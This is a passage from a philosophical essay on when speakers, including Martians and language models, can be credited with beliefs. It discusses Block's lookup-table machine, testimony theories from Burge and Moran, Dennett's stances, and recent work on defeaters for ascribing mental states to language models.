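Block takes the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and assumes, arbitrarily, as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The machine needs fewer entries if the team arranges them as a tree, with just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The number of replies then depends only on the judge's fifty sentences, and is about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰.

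On the same assumptions, the machine needs 10⁷⁵ replies ready for the judge's fifth sentence and 10⁹⁰ for his sixth. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each reply took up only one atom, the machine would run out of atoms about seven minutes into the hour.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) allows the judge longer messages, of up to 500 characters, with most of the words drawn from the 10,000 most common in English. He estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ such messages.

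| Assumption | Twenty-word sentences | Longer messages |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each remark by the judge | 20 words | up to 85 words |
| Possible remarks at each turn | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁶⁷ |
| Remarks by the judge in an hour | 50 | 50 |
| Replies the machine must store | 10⁷⁵⁰ | 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ |

McDermott gives the last figure as about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but fifty turns at his own rate come to 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. The error doesn't affect his argument. He adds that the machine must store the timing of each reply, since a judge would become suspicious if Aunt Bertha divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as she added 347 and 702.

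### Martians and a chess player

Requiring the right inner process may seem to demand that every thinker work as we do. Dummett's claim about the robot speaker draws much of its appeal from this worry, which Block shares. Suppose we meet Martians who behave just like us, and psychologists then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. One kind of mind might reason directly in English, while the other first translates English into an artificial language with simpler rules of inference. It would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this difference that the Martians are not intelligent.

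For psychologism to be true, at least one kind of processing must rule out intelligence, but intelligent systems need not all process information the same way. Similarly, a university can disqualify candidates who copy their answers without prescribing how everyone else must work theirs out. Dennett's argument about snow therefore does not refute Block's view, since Block can agree that people running different programs may share a belief, provided none of the programs is a lookup table.

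Block has another example for readers who suspect him of giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, using a method he got from a comic book. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the second grandmaster's answer, and plays that on the first board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Onlookers think Jones is a genius until they learn how he does it. We already withdraw our praise when we find that a performance merely echoes someone else's intelligence, so Block can say that he is following ordinary usage.

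However, the example supports less than Block needs. Jones cannot play well alone, so his wider conduct would expose him if someone offered him a single game. Block's machine needs no help during the test, and its programmers may all be dead. Block also thinks the machine is disqualified because its processing is too elementary, not because it echoes its programmers. He says in a footnote that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, though it would echo nobody. He suggests that richer processing may have to do with applying abstract principles to learning and problems, and wishes he could say more. He thinks a critic doesn't need a full theory, just as we wouldn't need a better definition of life to reject one that counted paper clips as alive. That is fair, but his verdict on the accidental machine then rests on little more than a conviction that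 looking things up is too simple to be thinking.

### Is the fault in what the machine says?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how one behaves or can behave. He takes from Wittgenstein the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, the processes inside may be chaotic.

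This view has some merit. A man who courts a woman by repeating lines that a friend whispers to him may sound charming, but he isn't really answering her. We can know this from how the conversation came about, without any theory of his brain. Block's machine may likewise never answer anyone, and only pass on answers that other people wrote. An interpretationist could readily accept this, because Davidson had asked for the history of a machine's words as well as the words themselves.

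But no one supplied the accidental machine with its words, so if it also lacks intelligence, the history of a machine's words can't be the whole explanation. Someone who defends judging intelligence by conduct might say that the two machines fail in different ways, or might accept that the accidental one thinks. The defender might also object that both machines stop talking after an hour. Block replies that human conversations end too, since few people could keep one up for ninety years. The defender can answer that people would continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never lost interest, whereas the machine would still run out of lines. Block grants this, but points out that the defender has now separated a speaker's mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, and so has begun to talk about the speaker's inner workings.

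### What an impossible machine can prove

Nobody could build the list, and McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that this makes the machine irrelevant to Turing's claim. On their reading, Turing claimed only that any machine that does well in his test *in the actual world* thinks, and an imaginary machine cannot refute that.

Block is arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence. If intelligence is by definition the capacity to converse sensibly, then an unintelligent thing with that capacity is as impossible as a married bachelor. One coherent description of such a thing refutes the definition, even if our physics forbids it. The description seems coherent. For example, the whole list might fit inside a machine the size of a human head in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible.

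This is a good reply to a definition, but it does not make conversation worse evidence in our own universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber considers Block's argument and asks how a tester could know that a computer had not simply memorised its answers (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015). The title of the paper he discusses there states his conclusion: "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". A system that copes with an hour of unrestricted questions cannot be reading its replies from Block's list, because the list would not fit in the universe, so the tester has learned something about the mechanism without opening the machine.

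A program might still combine a smaller list with some tricks. Block observes that ordinary people misread questions, get bored and talk about themselves, so a program with some stored conversations and ELIZA's methods might do as well as they do. McDermott objects that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If the judge gives his name and the program saves it for later, the list no longer needs a separate branch for every possible name, but the program has started to keep track of what people tell it. Someone who added enough such tricks would be doing research in artificial intelligence. We therefore need to worry less that a program relies on a list as the conversation becomes more varied and demanding, though five minutes of small talk do very little to rule that out.

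Dennett accepted a modest version of Block's conclusion. Commenting on an early draft at a conference in 1978, he suggested adding a condition that the system must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that any such condition concerns inner processing and so concedes psychologism. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, an economical lookup machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid such growth altogether, humans might not. Block is right about the concession, but it makes little practical difference to Dennett's position, because no speaker we are likely to meet could talk for long using such a search.

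Block doubts that the condition would exclude every unintelligent machine. He imagines a robot whose computer holds a complete description of your psychology. If someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the computer works out from the description that you would answer "Heraclitus", and the robot gives that answer. Block thinks it far from obvious that handling descriptions of your thoughts amounts to thinking, though he admits that he has not fully argued for this. The example is much less persuasive than the list, since the computer may have to perform a step for each step in your own reasoning.

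### Could the list be a mind in another form?

McDermott thinks the list is absurdly large but grants, for the sake of argument, that it exists. He denies that we can dismiss it as unintelligent. He starts by assuming that a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, except perhaps for conscious feeling. The program stores beliefs, such as that her husband is called Herb. At each turn it reads the judge's remark, works out a reply and updates the stored beliefs.

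Compilers, which translate programs into instructions a computer can run, often make the programs faster by doing some calculations in advance. McDermott applies the same idea without limit. The judge can make only a finite number of first remarks, so we can work out the program's reaction to each one beforehand and keep just the result. We then do the same for every second remark, and so on to the end of the hour. By then the program has turned into Block's list. It no longer has a store of beliefs, and the name "Herb" appears separately in an enormous number of prepared replies. None of the changes affected what the program would say, and McDermott sees no point at which it could have stopped being intelligent.

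His argument is hard to reconcile with his refusal to count a list that actors wrote by imagining every conversation. He argues that if actors prepared their answers one remark ahead of the judge, the judge would still be talking to them with a slight delay, and that preparing two or fifty remarks ahead would only lengthen the delay. But working out the model's reactions in advance requires putting it through the reasoning that each remark calls for. By the same argument, the judge is then talking to the original model with a delay. Any thinking happened before the conversation began, and looking up the results adds none.

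McDermott is more convincing when he objects to a popular shortcut argument. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare the machine with someone who can give square roots only by looking them up, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that the part that does the looking up is only a part of the machine, and that we can learn no more about the whole from its ignorance than we can learn about a person from the ignorance of a single brain cell.

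### A body under remote control

In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a body that looks and acts like a human being but is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite set of instructions about what a typical human with a given past would do in response to a given stimulus, and it makes the body move accordingly. This is Block's list again, except that the replies come from outside the body that utters them.

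Suppose that a woman on Mars takes over from the computer, hearing through the body's ears and speaking through its mouth. When the body utters the words "The bridge is closed", it is the woman who believes it. A listener who credited the body with the belief would be wrong about who was speaking. Block makes a similar point about a two-way radio, which emits sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions. But the programmers of Block's machine never hear what the judge says, so the machine has a capacity to reply that the radio lacks.

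If surgeons moved your brain into the next building and connected it to your body by radio, you would presumably keep your beliefs, so distance doesn't matter here. The important question is which system the conduct belongs to, and interpretationists can ask it too. Cutting the link silences the body but leaves the woman able to talk as before, so the beliefs that explain the conversation are hers. A listener could find this out by jamming the signal, without opening the body. In practice he would hardly need to, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars and the replies would come after long pauses.

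### Belief as an inner representation

Block describes a process that rules out intelligence. Representationalists about belief go further and say what kind of inner state a believer must have. Jerry Fodor developed the best-known version of this view in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). On his view, someone who believes that the bridge is closed has an inner representation with that meaning, which combines with other beliefs to produce conclusions and with desires to produce actions. If the same representation played a different role, it might be a hope that the bridge is closed.

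Fodor thinks that these representations have parts, much as sentences have words. Anyone who can think that the bridge is closed and the ferry open can also think that the ferry is closed and the bridge open. This would be a strange coincidence if each thought were a separate state with no parts, but we should expect it if the thinker builds thoughts from reusable parts. Sela's interpreter explained her language in the same way when he found that "tama" and "solu" recurred.

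Fodor's view gives a better reason than Block's for denying that the lookup machine believes the bridge is closed. The machine stores the words "The bridge is closed" in many entries, but no single state leads it to recommend the ferry, mention the barriers and warn a man with a cart. Each reply has its own entry, and we could delete any entry without affecting the other replies.

The main rivals of representationalism are dispositional accounts, on which believing something is just being ready to act, speak and feel in certain ways. In *Against Dispositionalism* (2018), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that such accounts don't explain what produces this readiness, which is what a psychologist wants to know. They propose that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that these relations count as *believing* because of the psychological laws that govern how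 people acquire, store and change beliefs. For example, some experiments suggest that people accept a claim as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. If so, a distracted reader may believe a sentence that the experimenter has marked as false. A list of what believers tend to do would not explain this. A dispositionalist can accept the experiments, however, and reply that they are evidence about what causes belief in humans rather than about what belief is.

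Andrew Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, also sides with representationalism, but his discussion raises a difficulty for it. When a dog and a man smell sausages and head for the kitchen, both seem to believe there is food there. Yet they probably store this information in different formats, and the man can draw many more conclusions from it. Moore allows that whether they share a belief may depend on what we are trying to explain. A representationalist who required the same format in every believer would fall into the chauvinism that Block was careful to avoid.

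Dennett raised a different objection. A programmer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Everyone who played against it could see what he meant, but no part of the program represented such a rule. The habit came from the combined effect of other instructions. Fodor answers that a system can follow rules without representing them, but it must represent whatever it reasons about. On this view, the program represents the position of its queen but has no belief about when queens should come out. Dennett would still attribute the belief because doing so helps an opponent win.

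### If no separate state caused the action

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon start from a view like Fodor's. They argue that when we explain people by their beliefs, we assume that each belief is a distinct state that can act by itself. For example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to see her research assistant, and believes she can do either at her office. When she goes there, we can make sense of the idea that only the e-mail moved her, even though the other reason would have been enough.

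Ramsey, Stich and Garon then describe a small neural network trained to judge sixteen simple propositions, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. It stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its units, and almost every connection helps it to judge almost every proposition. When they trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and one more, its connection strengths differed throughout, and nobody could identify a part that held the extra proposition. If human memory works like this, there may be no fact about which of Alice's beliefs caused her to go to the office. They conclude that in that case there are no beliefs, because nothing in us is at all like what people describe when they talk about beliefs.

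Both halves of this conditional conclusion are open to question. Information spread across a network's connections may still appear as distinct patterns in its activations, which researchers train probes to find. It is also doubtful that we make such a definite claim about the brain in ordinary talk. When we say that Alice went for the e-mail, we may mean that she would have stayed at home if the office connection had been down, and would still have gone if her assistant had been away. That could be true however her brain stores information. Andrew Moore defends the concept of belief more cautiously. He accepts that psychologists may one day split it into several more precise concepts, but thinks it premature to discard it before they have worked out the replacements.

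### Requiring a process and inspecting it

Even if Block and Fodor are right that belief depends on what goes on inside a system, it doesn't follow that we have to look inside before ascribing a belief. Block himself distinguishes between defining the word "water", which any English speaker can do by mentioning the colourless liquid in lakes, and saying what water is, which took chemistry. Something that is not H₂O is not water, however much it looks like it. Yet people recognised water long before they knew this, and in everyday life even chemists usually recognise it without a test.

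If Block is right about the lookup machine, the capacity to talk sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, but his own figures show that we need not suspect the next fluent speaker of using a list. The chess example shows, more practically, that learning how a performance came about can defeat what we would otherwise infer from it. Even there, the onlookers could have learned how Jones was playing by watching him walk from board to board. Peacocke's body example shows that we might also attribute a belief to the wrong thing. To avoid that, we need to find out where the replies come from, which may or may not require looking inside anything.

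Fodor could hardly ask us to inspect people before ascribing beliefs to them, because the success of everyday ascription is one of his main reasons for thinking that beliefs are real inner states. He points out that a stranger can telephone from another state, invite him to lecture, and then count on finding him at the airport the following week. Such predictions would be useless if we had to examine each other's brains before making them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon, by contrast, make every ascription depend on an open question about how the brain works. But that question is about human brains in general, so it gives no one a reason to examine Alice before believing her.

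With people, we can fairly safely infer mechanism from conduct. If we know that most people's talk about bridges comes from beliefs about bridges, we can assume the same of a new acquaintance, who has a similar brain and learned to speak in a similar way. We cannot simply assume this of a Martian or a language model. Block's list is too large for either of them to be using one, but there may be many other explanations of how they talk so well.

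## The view that speakers are believed until a specific reason tells against it

A driver asks for directions at a petrol station, and the cashier tells him the bridge is closed. Because she said so, he takes her to believe it. He has no theory of belief, and he hasn't reasoned that her brain resembles his own. Defenders of the third view think he needs neither, and that he may take her at her word until he meets a defeater, a specific reason not to. They must explain where this right comes from and what cancels it. Whether it also covers speakers who are not human is a separate question.

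### Burge on what understanding entitles us to

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines a conversation with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. Her listener has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. According to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, he may believe her. Followers of David Hume would tell him to suspend judgement until he has independent grounds for thinking she is sincere and knows what she is talking about.

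The American philosopher Tyler Burge sides with Reid. In "Content Preservation" (1993) he defends the Acceptance Principle, which holds that if someone presents something as true and you understand it, you are entitled to accept it unless you have stronger reasons not to. By "entitlement" Burge means a right to believe something even without having a reason for it. Anyone who sees a red cup is entitled to believe it is there, though few people could explain why they should trust their eyesight. If the stranger lies and gives no sign of it, her listener is still entitled to the false belief he forms.

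Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons. He then argues that a rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being has senses and a memory, corrects its mistakes, and does not make claims about matters on which it is incompetent. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) distinguishes two default entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on your own understanding of what was said and one to rely on the rationality of the source. Experience can defeat either. The listener might discover that he misheard the name of the town, or that the stranger has a concussion. But Burge thinks the entitlements rest on the nature of reason and understanding, not on a record of how often strangers have been right.

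One objection is that rational people lie when it suits them. Burge replies that reason has the function of presenting truth regardless of anyone's special interests. A liar may be acting rationally on the whole, but he is working against that function, and a hearer with no special ground for suspicion may presume that the speaker isn't lying. Burge needs this presumption to connect truth with belief. If the listener may presume that the stranger is sincere as well as competent, he may conclude both that she grew up in Spokane and that she *believes* she did.

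Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. He points out that things can have functions they seldom perform. For example, a rabbit's danger detector may go off mostly when there is no danger, and still save enough rabbits to be worth having. Also, most of what people tell us depends at least partly on perception, and Burge no longer claims that perception is *necessarily* reliable, even in normal conditions.

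Graham's remaining doubt is the most serious. My faculty of reason may have the function of giving me the truth whatever my interests are, but it does not follow that it has the function of giving you the truth. A wife who ignores overwhelming evidence of her husband's affair because the belief would ruin her life has reasoned badly, even if she is better off. But someone who lies to prevent a great harm need not have reasoned badly, because assertions are actions, and people routinely weigh practical reasons for and against actions.

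This dispute affects what we should think about speakers who are not human. If Burge is right, his principle covers any rational source, whether, as Graham observes, the source is a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob. But if we are entitled to believe strangers because of contingent facts about human social life, such as the trouble known liars get into, we need some other basis for believing a Martian.

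A hearer can also find a rational source without finding out who it is. Burge's "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998) extended his account to computer-aided proof and to our knowledge that other minds exist (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Tyler Burge*). In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. A mathematician who relies on the output is relying on a rational source even if the computer understands nothing, because people wrote the program. Anyone who relies on Block's lookup machine is likewise relying on its programmers. A hearer who understands a sentence may therefore be entitled to presume that there is a mind somewhere behind it, and still be wrong to attribute a belief to the thing that uttered it.

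### What a speaker offers when she tells you something

Hume's modern followers treat testimony as evidence like any other. If a colleague says that the bridge is closed, that is evidence that she believes it, much as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm. Her belief is in turn evidence that the bridge is closed, since she drove past this morning. On this view, a hearer infers what a speaker believes from what she says, and a brain scan would be more evidence of the same kind.

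Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, thinks this leaves out what is special about being told something. Developing an idea of Angus Ross's, he argues that a speaker gives her hearer an assurance by freely taking responsibility for the truth of what she says, and that this makes her words a reason to believe it.

Moran's argument depends on the fact that people speak deliberately. If you see your colleague wheeling her bicycle to the ferry, you might conclude that she thinks the bridge is closed. Her behaviour loses most of its value as evidence if you then learn that she staged it for your benefit. When she *tells* you that the bridge is closed, she is also acting for your benefit, and wants you to see that she is, but this doesn't undermine what she says. Moran draws on Paul Grice, who compared showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man to drawing him a picture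 of the same scene. The photograph would inform him even if he found it by accident, but the drawing informs him only if he realises that the person who drew it means to tell him something. Words are like the drawing in this respect. A sentence that anyone can utter at will looks like rather poor evidence when considered merely as a symptom, so Moran concludes that its force must come from the speaker's vouching for it.

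Defenders of the evidence view can fairly reply that people who plant footprints usually want to mislead us, whereas people who tell us about road closures usually don't, and that we have learned this difference from experience. They can also point to eavesdroppers, as Jennifer Lackey has done. A man at the next table who overhears the colleague learns that the bridge is closed just as well as the friend she is talking to, though she has assured him of nothing. Moran can answer that her friend has a right to complain if she was careless, while the eavesdropper doesn't. That seems correct, but it concerns what she owes each of them, and both of them still know the bridge is closed. Moran himself accepts that an assurance is a *good* reason only if the speaker is knowledgeable and trustworthy, and we often learn whether a speaker is from ordinary evidence.

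Moran's account is stronger on the relation between speaker and hearer. Suppose the friend answers, "How interesting that you think so," and makes a note of it. He has correctly ascribed to the colleague the belief that the bridge is closed. But he has treated her remark as a fact about her when she was offering him her word about the bridge, and she may reasonably feel slighted. So a hearer can ascribe a belief to a speaker without believing *her*. Similarly, an investigator who looked only at the mechanism behind her words might learn what she believes, but he would not have taken her word for anything.

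### Evidence against the statement, and evidence about the speaker

Someone who by default accepts a colleague's statement that the bridge is closed accepts both that it is closed and that the colleague believes it is. Evidence can undermine one of these conclusions without undermining the other.

| What the listener finds out | Is the bridge closed? | Does she believe it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Cars are crossing the bridge | No | Probably |
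| She read last year's notice by mistake | He can't tell | Yes |
| She wants him to arrive late | He can't tell | Doubtful |
| She was reading aloud from a card in a language she doesn't know | He can't tell | Her words don't show it either way |

The cars show that her statement is false, but the listener can still attribute the belief to her much as before. They may even make her conduct easier to understand, since a woman who takes the ferry past an open bridge presumably thinks the bridge is closed. The old notice removes the listener's reason for accepting the statement without showing that it is false. It also explains why she believes the statement, so he has no reason to doubt that she does.

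The card is a much more serious matter because her words do not track her beliefs at all. She would have uttered the same sounds whatever she believed about the bridge, so he can learn nothing about her beliefs from them, even if the sentence on the card is true. A liar's words, however, depend very closely on his beliefs. He says that the bridge is closed *because* he thinks it is open, and he would probably have said something else if he thought otherwise.

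The same distinction applies to language models. A false answer alone is like the cars on the bridge, however confidently the model gives it. It would be more worrying if the model said the bridge was open or closed according to how politely the driver asked, because its answer would then depend on something other than a view about the bridge.

### Dealing with a person and managing one

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson described two ways of regarding people. We take the participant attitude towards people we are involved with, and it includes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. For example, I resent someone who treads on my hand out of contempt, and I am grateful to someone who goes out of her way to help me. When we take the objective attitude, we see someone as a case to treat or a problem to handle. Strawson says that we may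 negotiate with a person we regard wholly in this way, but we can at most pretend to reason or quarrel with him. Taking somebody's word, like reasoning and quarrelling, requires the participant attitude. If I regard you purely as someone to manage, I can work out what you believe, but I can't really accept your assurance.

Strawson distinguishes two kinds of plea for someone who has done harm. "She didn't know" and "They pushed her" are reasons not to resent what she did, but we go on treating her as an ordinary person. "He's only a child" and "He's severely deranged" are reasons to give up the participant attitude towards him, at least in part. The old notice is like a plea of the first kind, since it excuses the colleague's mistake and leaves her as good a speaker as before. We can also take the objective attitude towards a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or because the relationship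 has become exhausting, so taking it towards a speaker doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the speaker.

Strawson then asks whether we should regard everyone objectively if all human behaviour has prior causes. He thinks that we couldn't sustain this attitude, and that we never adopt it for that reason. When we stop resenting a deranged man, we do so because of his derangement, not because we have accepted a theory that applies to everyone. Defenders of the default view say much the same about defeaters, arguing that a consideration that counts equally against every speaker gives us no particular reason to doubt any one of them.

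Dennett's personal stance is close to the participant attitude. As Strander explains in *Tropism and Equivocation*, Dennett's "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973) builds the moral or personal stance on the intentional stance. We can hold a thing responsible only if we can explain what it does by its beliefs and desires, but we can explain a chess computer's moves that way without blaming it for anything.

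In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett discusses six conditions for being a person. Persons are rational, we ascribe mental states to them, and others take a certain stance towards them. They can return that stance, they can communicate in words, and they are conscious in some special way, perhaps by being conscious of themselves. Returning the stance requires beliefs about other people's beliefs. Giving an assurance seems to require them too, because a speaker who had no idea that her hearer could believe anything could not invite him to believe her.

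We can easily credit a creature with beliefs of this sort too quickly. Peter Ashley told Dennett that his dog whimpered for the chair he was sitting in, then scratched at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe, falsely, that she wanted to go out. But Dennett points out that she may simply have learned that scratching makes Ashley walk to the door. This simpler explanation is enough if scratching has often got the door opened before, but it would not have been if she had done something new, such as growling at the window. Here the simpler explanation defeats the more generous one, and we can choose between them by finding out what else the dog does.

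We can also give up the personal stance only in part. Dennett observes that when we declare a man insane, we stop holding him accountable and take away most of his rights, but still deal with him much like anyone else. We may still ask him whether it is raining and believe his answer. Whether a patient believes what he says is therefore a separate question from whether his diagnosis excuses him from blame.

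In *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, Young attacks the idea that taking a stance towards something helps to make it a person. Jews in Nazi Germany were persons whatever stance their rulers took. If our attitude determines who is a person, the concept covers anything we choose to treat as one. If a person must actually meet all six of Dennett's conditions, the concept may cover nobody, because Dennett admits that they describe an ideal that human beings only approximate. Young is surely right that a stance can be mistaken, and users do not give a program beliefs by treating it as a person.

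Young also invents a creature called Grundy, who mistakes humans for hostile machines and kills them. Grundy has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs, but Young thinks we would still hold him responsible. That is doubtful, since Grundy could not understand a reproach as coming from someone he had wronged. But he clearly has beliefs, including the belief that he is in danger. So a creature can have beliefs even if it does not qualify for the personal stance.

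### Whether a mechanical explanation pushes out a personal one

Dennett's "Mechanism and Responsibility" argues against the principle that a mechanical explanation of what someone does makes any explanation by beliefs and desires false. If that principle were true, a complete account of the colleague's brain would show that her belief was not why she said the bridge was closed. Neuroscience would eventually defeat every ascription of belief, without a specific reason against any one of them.

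Alasdair MacIntyre had argued for something like this. He called behaviour rational if a relevant consideration can influence it. He reasoned that if giving a man new information is both necessary and sufficient to change his mind, the state of his glands cannot also have been sufficient. Dennett uses a digger wasp to explain what he thinks underlies this argument. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag it inside. This looks sensible until an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She then drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, and she does the same if the cricket is moved again. She is following a short routine that takes no account of the inspection she has just made. Any finite mechanism must overlook something relevant, so people may seem to differ from the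 wasp only in being more elaborate.

Dennett accepts that people overlook things, and concludes that they are imperfectly rational. The explanation by beliefs fails for the wasp because her routine is so simple. Twenty volumes of physiology describing a man's control system would not show that he had no reasons for what he did. Strander notices, however, that Dennett has made MacIntyre's definition stricter. MacIntyre required that *some* relevant consideration be able to influence behaviour, and Dennett answers him as though he had said *any*. MacIntyre's own argument has a more direct answer. New information has to reach a man through his ears and brain before it can change his mind, so the physical causes that suffice for the change may include the effects of hearing it. Those causes would work through his deliberation, and he would still have changed his mind because of what he heard.

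A mechanical explanation does replace a personal one, though, when it shows that what happened did not depend on the person's reasons. In *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, a master's thesis, Puttergill (1997) describes a woman called Josephine who smashes a priceless Ming vase. In one version she has an epileptic seizure. In another she covets the vase, knows she can never own it, and wants nobody else to have it. Presumably events in her brain lead up to the smash in both versions, so the existence of such events can't be what distinguishes them. During the seizure, the vase would have broken whatever Josephine wanted or believed, but when she acted from spite, it would have survived if she had thought she could buy it the next day.

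Puttergill would not find this enough for blame. He argues that Dennett reconciles mechanism only with a thin kind of explanation by beliefs and desires. He also argues that we hold people responsible only if they are the ultimate source of what they do, and that Josephine is not if the causes of her spite lay beyond her control. He may be right about blame, but ascribing a belief requires much less. Nobody supposes that the colleague must be the ultimate source of her belief about the bridge, which she formed because she saw barriers, without choosing to see them.

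In *Personal and Sub-Personal*, Hornsby (2000) gives a different reason why the two sorts of explanation do not compete. She defends a distinction that Dennett drew in 1969, and in her view later abandoned, between explaining what people do and explaining what goes on in their brains and nerves. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, we already know what difference your thought made, since you would have taken another bus if you had thought otherwise. Hornsby denies that anyone could explain your boarding the bus a second time by nerve impulses, the way physicists re-explain the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The personal explanation shows why it made sense for you to get on, and nerve impulses can neither make sense nor fail to make sense.

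If Hornsby is right, nothing in a complete map of the colleague's brain could replace her reasons in explaining why she told her friend about the bridge. But facts about the brain can still show that there is no personal explanation to find. Josephine's seizure is one such fact, and once we know about it, we have grounds to stop looking for her reasons.

### Language models and the two families of defeater

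Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, apply the default to language models. They use the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a pen-pal you have corresponded with all your life. You would not need to see him to conclude that he had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to change your view only because he turned out to be a machine. They argue that after a long and coherent exchange, we should ascribe mental states to whatever we are talking to unless we have a reason not to. They restrict this to states such as belief and desire, which on some respectable theories require little of the believer, and advise far more caution about conscious experience.

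Grzankowski and colleagues' default differs slightly from Burge's. As Graham explains Burge's position, a hearer outside normal conditions keeps his entitlement as long as he has no reason to think he is outside them. Normal conditions for understanding speech are roughly those in which people evolved language and learned their own, and someone who opens a chatbot knows he is not in them. Grzankowski and colleagues can avoid this problem because they begin from a long conversation, whereas Burge needs only one intelligible sentence. But this makes their default depend more on evidence than it first appears to.

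They then examine two families of defeater, the first of which is *failure to generalise*. If a student does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect that he has memorised the answers. Critics reason the same way when a model solves a problem and then fails a slightly altered version of it.

Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures can count against a model, but only if lacking the ability is the best explanation for them. Some models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive words in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. Other failures resemble human ones. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son." Many models correctly answered that the surgeon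 was the boy's mother, but they still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They say "two", although Noah built the Ark, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

The comparison is a good defence against hasty dismissals, but it doesn't show that the models believe anything. It also works best for isolated slips. If a model's answers about the bridge changed with every irrelevant change of wording, the fact that people occasionally misread a question would not excuse it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against ascribing a mental state. They add that it is hard to say in general how far a model's performance can differ from a human's before the ascription fails,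 because theories of belief differ over which features of human belief are essential. Critics find failures of this kind by asking more questions, so this family of defeaters does not require anyone to examine the model's inner mechanism.

The second family of arguments appeals to a *debunking causal history*, either how engineers trained the model or how it produces its output. Critics may take either sort of fact to make mental states *superfluous*, because we can explain the words without them, or to *rule them out*, because a necessary condition is absent. A critic might say, for instance, that a model's apparent assertions are just successful predictions of the next word, so we don't need beliefs to explain them. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot express communicative intent, since its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

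An argument that mental states are superfluous has to pass two tests. The debunking explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and it must be the better of the two. "It only multiplies matrices" fails the first test because it is compatible with the system having beliefs, just as a description of neurons is compatible with a person having them. "It only predicts the next word" also fails, because predicting a word can require reasoning. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system might do some logic. Such explanations also do poorly on the second test, because they fit every possible output equally well and so can't be used to predict which ones will occur, whereas someone who thinks a model believes the bridge is closed can predict that it will recommend the ferry.

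Grzankowski and colleagues reply to Bender and colleagues that a model might have learned to represent people's states of mind during training, and that the burden is on the critic to show that it hasn't. They add that we know too little about minds to be confident about which kinds of history a mental state requires.

They concede one important case. Models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe their experiences, and this plausibly explains why they produce such descriptions themselves, without our having to suppose that they feel anything. A sceptic might extend the point to belief, since the same texts are full of sentences beginning "I believe", and this does make a model's *reports* of its beliefs weak evidence. But the case for ascribing a belief about the bridge rests mainly on the route the model recommends, the questions it answers consistently and the corrections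 it makes. It is much harder to say what comparable evidence a text-producing system could give of having an experience, apart from reporting one.

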